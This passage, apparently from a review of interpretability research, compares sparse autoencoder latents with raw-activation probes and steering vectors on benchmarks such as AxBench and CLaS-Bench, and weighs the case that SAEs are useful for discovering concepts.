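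An earlier result from Anthropic slightly favoured SAE probes. That comparison used the highest value each latent or raw coordinate reached anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this method suits raw activations poorly, because their individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. On 60 of their tasks, SAE probes that pooled latents this way beat last-token raw probes 19.6% of the time. When the researchers added a better raw method, which learns one direction for deciding which tokens matter and another for reading the concept from them, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. As in the early work on circuits, much of the apparent advantage came from comparing latents with the wrong raw units.

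One result does favour a latent. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a vote among three language models differed from about a quarter of its labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did, probably because logistic regression had learned some of the labelling errors, while the SAE was trained without labels. But the two methods were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been somewhat worse on the other sentences.

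### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested whether probes could recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, a task that matters for safety. They trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on different datasets that included new jailbreaks and harmless requests containing harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of the text's key words.

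An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No single latent fit even the training set well. A probe on about 20 latents did, but it performed distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction. Its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for familiar data, but 0.048 lower for the new data. The probe could use every latent's contribution, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain this loss. The SAE's error, which denoising discards, seems to have contained information that helped the original probe generalise.

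However, Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued in a comment on these results that sparse probing is not a good test of an SAE. He said the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false even if the SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable parts. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggests the SAE hadn't found the right concepts.

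Both points seem partly right. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case the sparse probes would fail with any SAE. But that doesn't explain why the full reconstruction also did worse.

The SAE did help the researchers clean their data. They noticed a latent for question marks and realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's excellent results are partly due to the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI text, where the AI text more often ended with a full stop. They could also find this flaw by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

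### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering for 500 concepts in each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For the supervised methods, a language model wrote 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. To score steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows averages over the four layers.

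| Method | What it needs | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The concept's name | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Positive examples | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | The concept's name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by examples | Labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
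| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. Its steering score is more than twice that of the difference of means, so the simple formulas don't find the best raw direction for steering.

Much of the SAE's initial weakness at detection came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of its latents. The concepts were taken from these descriptions, so each one supposedly had a matching latent already. But choosing the latent that best separated the labelled examples, regardless of its description, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 with no change to the SAE. The detection test wasn't very demanding, though, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

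Labels didn't improve the SAE's steering. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered badly, as the formality example would lead us to expect.

### Can better labels rescue SAE steering?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions of latents. They replaced these with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they measured how well its firing predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as latents that appeared to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent–tag pairs from each forum. To steer, they fixed the latent at a high value tuned for each pair.

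On several forums, the average steering score was close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6 for this model, but still below prompting. The improvement probably didn't come from the steering procedure, because 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as badly as in AxBench. Removing the filter for effects on the output also made only a modest difference. So the latents that Jørgensen and Hansen chose mainly for when they fire often caused the model to write about the matching topic, which is good evidence that these latents don't just reflect correlations in the text.

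Jørgensen and Hansen's result is weaker evidence that SAEs steer better than raw directions. They tested only concepts that the SAE had already proved good at recognising, while the LoRA and difference-of-means scores came from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which suggests that the tags were easier. A fair comparison would require differences of means computed for the same tags from the same posts.

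### Steering towards a language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) shows the largest gap in favour of raw directions. It tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score, given here as a percentage, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the answers' relevance to the question. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with selected target languages.

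| Target language | Difference of means | Language-specific neurons | SAE | Instruction in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.6 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| Ukrainian | 92.9 | 91.6 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| German | 95.4 | 96.5 | 51.2 | 70.6 |
| Vietnamese | 96.9 | 95.0 | 11.3 | 79.9 |
| Japanese | 84.6 | 83.5 | 10.0 | 48.0 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.5 | 80.1 | 42.3 | 67.7 |

The SAE method also uses a difference of means, but computes it from latents. If Δ is the difference between the average latent values for two languages, the method adds αΔ/‖Δ‖ to the latents, decodes the result and adds back the SAE's original error. Everything except the change then cancels, and the new activation is

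h + αW_decΔ/‖Δ‖

This method also adds a fixed vector, W_decΔ, to the activation. This vector is the difference between the two languages' mean activations minus the difference between their mean SAE errors. If the SAE reconstructs Japanese text badly, for example, the error may contain much of what distinguishes Japanese, and the steering vector will lack it.

The researchers suggest that reconstruction error or gaps in the SAE's training data could explain the low scores. The large differences between languages fit this explanation. SAEs were also available for only five layers of this model, whereas the raw methods could use any layer. The SAE method worked best at the highest strength the researchers tried, so a higher one might have improved its scores. These SAEs therefore performed worse than a raw direction, but the size of the gap may not generalize to other SAEs.

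### Using an SAE to clean a steering vector

A researcher can use a raw direction and an SAE together. A difference of means contains whatever else differs between the two sets of examples besides the concept, and an SAE might help remove it.

In an early Google DeepMind experiment on GPT-2 XL, Conmy and Nanda compared steering with sparse autoencoder latents to steering with existing vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts. The anger vector was the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". They found that the most active latent on "Anger" represented anger, and steered with its decoder direction alone. This produced more angry words than the original vector for the same damage to the model's general predictions.

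The results for weddings were mixed. The original steering vector was the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and on the same sentence with "do not". Conmy and Nanda passed both activations through the SAE and subtracted the reconstructions. The resulting vector was worse at medium steering strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. It became much worse when they kept only latents that were active on the positive prompt and seemed relevant. Some latents from the negative prompt mattered, although it wasn't clear why. Removing just two directions from the original vector did help. Both represented spaces and were there only because the researchers had padded the shorter prompt.

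Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, turned this idea into a general method. They encode all the positive and negative examples and calculate how much each latent's average value differs between the two groups. They keep the k latents with the largest differences, set the rest to zero, decode, and add back the SAE's error. They then compute a difference of means or train a probe on these filtered activations.

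Because the method restores the error, it doesn't replace the activation with a reconstruction. It subtracts only the contributions of the latents it drops. For the difference of means, the filtered vector is

v′ = v − Σ (āⱼ⁺ − āⱼ⁻)dⱼ

where the sum runs over the dropped latents, āⱼ⁺ and āⱼ⁻ are latent j's averages in the two groups, and dⱼ is its decoder direction. Each dropped term is relatively small, but there can be thousands of them.

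Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including flattery and refusal, with 50 open-ended prompts for each. The success rate is the percentage of prompts that produce the desired answer with steering, minus the percentage that do so without it. They emphasise the best k for each behaviour, which favours their method because the best of its four results is compared with a single result for the original vector. Averaging over the six behaviours for each k is fairer.

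| Latents kept | Difference of means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 12.3% |

Filtering improved the difference of means for three of the four values of k, but made the probe worse for all four. The best average gain, at k = 1,000, was 11 more successes in 300 prompts, which could be chance. In Gemma 2 2B, with three behaviours, the average rose from 10.7% to 16% at k = 50 but barely changed at the other three values of k.

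### Does the SAE or the selection do the work?

Zhao and colleagues also amplified the dropped latents instead of removing them, which generally made steering less successful. This shows that a large amount of irrelevant signal is harmful, but not that the normal amount is. It also doesn't show that an SAE is the best way to remove that signal, because their main comparison doesn't include a version that selects the relevant signal without an SAE.

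That control would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same activations by their principal components or by random orthogonal directions, keep the k components whose averages differ most between the two groups, and steer with those. They could also drop the same number of SAE latents at random. If the SAE's latents correspond to meaningful features, the concept should be concentrated in a few of them, and steering with SAE latents should stay effective at a much smaller k than steering with the other components. If principal components did just as well, the benefit would come from using labels to discard small differences.

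The existing evidence suggests that choosing which latents to use or remove is essential. Without that selection, an SAE lowered performance on new harmful requests and in *CLaS-Bench*, and had mixed effects on the wedding vector. Using labels to choose latents greatly improved detection in AxBench with the same SAE. The wedding vector improved when Conmy and Nanda removed two identifiable directions and kept everything else, including the part that the SAE couldn't reconstruct.

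The anger latent is the best evidence that the SAE can contribute something too, since its direction worked better than the vector it came from. But that vector came from a single pair of prompts, which makes it unusually noisy. Averaging over hundreds of varied examples would also remove much of the noise, without an SAE.

### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but argue that they are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. Researchers supply the concept for detection and steering, but they use discovery to find out which concept is relevant, and it may be one they are already familiar with.

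Their main example is Movva and others' method for generating hypotheses. Given a set of news headlines and the number of clicks each received, the method trains an SAE on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts), finds latents that predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than raw embedding coordinates, topic models, short word sequences or direct prompting of a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

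Peng and colleagues also point to research on how language models work, in which a feature for "rabbit" was active after a model had written a line of verse ending in "grab it" and before it wrote the next line. This suggested that the model was planning its rhyme, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on the model. Other researchers used SAEs to study human preference data for training chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

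An imperfect latent does less harm when it is used to generate hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to a correct hypothesis, such as that protests attract clicks. The researcher can then test the hypothesis without the SAE by labeling the headlines for protests directly.

Marks describes a situation between the two, in which the researcher knows the concept but has no data that isolates it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, he and his colleagues removed latents related to gender from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, without needing examples labelled by gender. An SAE has an advantage here over a difference of means, which can't be computed without such examples. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, which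 makes the success less impressive.

Even for discovery, an SAE needs to outperform other methods that work without labels. Another commenter on Smith and colleagues' results compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and said it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than the alternatives. The raw embedding coordinates in the headline study are a weak baseline if, like residual coordinates, they have no special meaning. Clustering is a serious alternative, since simple k-means separated the topics within a neuron's activations about as well as a transcoder did.

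A fair test would give SAEs, k-means and principal components the same embeddings, the same number of candidate units and the same language model to describe them. Each end of a principal component should count as a separate unit, since positive and negative values may mean different things. Researchers would then count how many distinct hypotheses hold up on new texts that people have labelled independently. They could also hide a known effect in the data, for example by adding clicks to every headline that expresses surprise, and see which methods find it. Comparing the results with those of an SAE with random encoder directions would show how much of any success comes from having many sparse units to choose from.

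SAEs should have the clearest advantage when concepts combine freely. K-means puts each text in a single cluster, so a headline that is both a question and about cats has to go in a cluster for questions, a cluster for cats, or a cluster for questions about cats. Twenty concepts that can each be present or absent form about a million combinations, but an SAE could represent them with 20 latents. If SAEs found no more hidden effects than k-means even in data like this, it would be hard to argue that they are especially good at discovering concepts.
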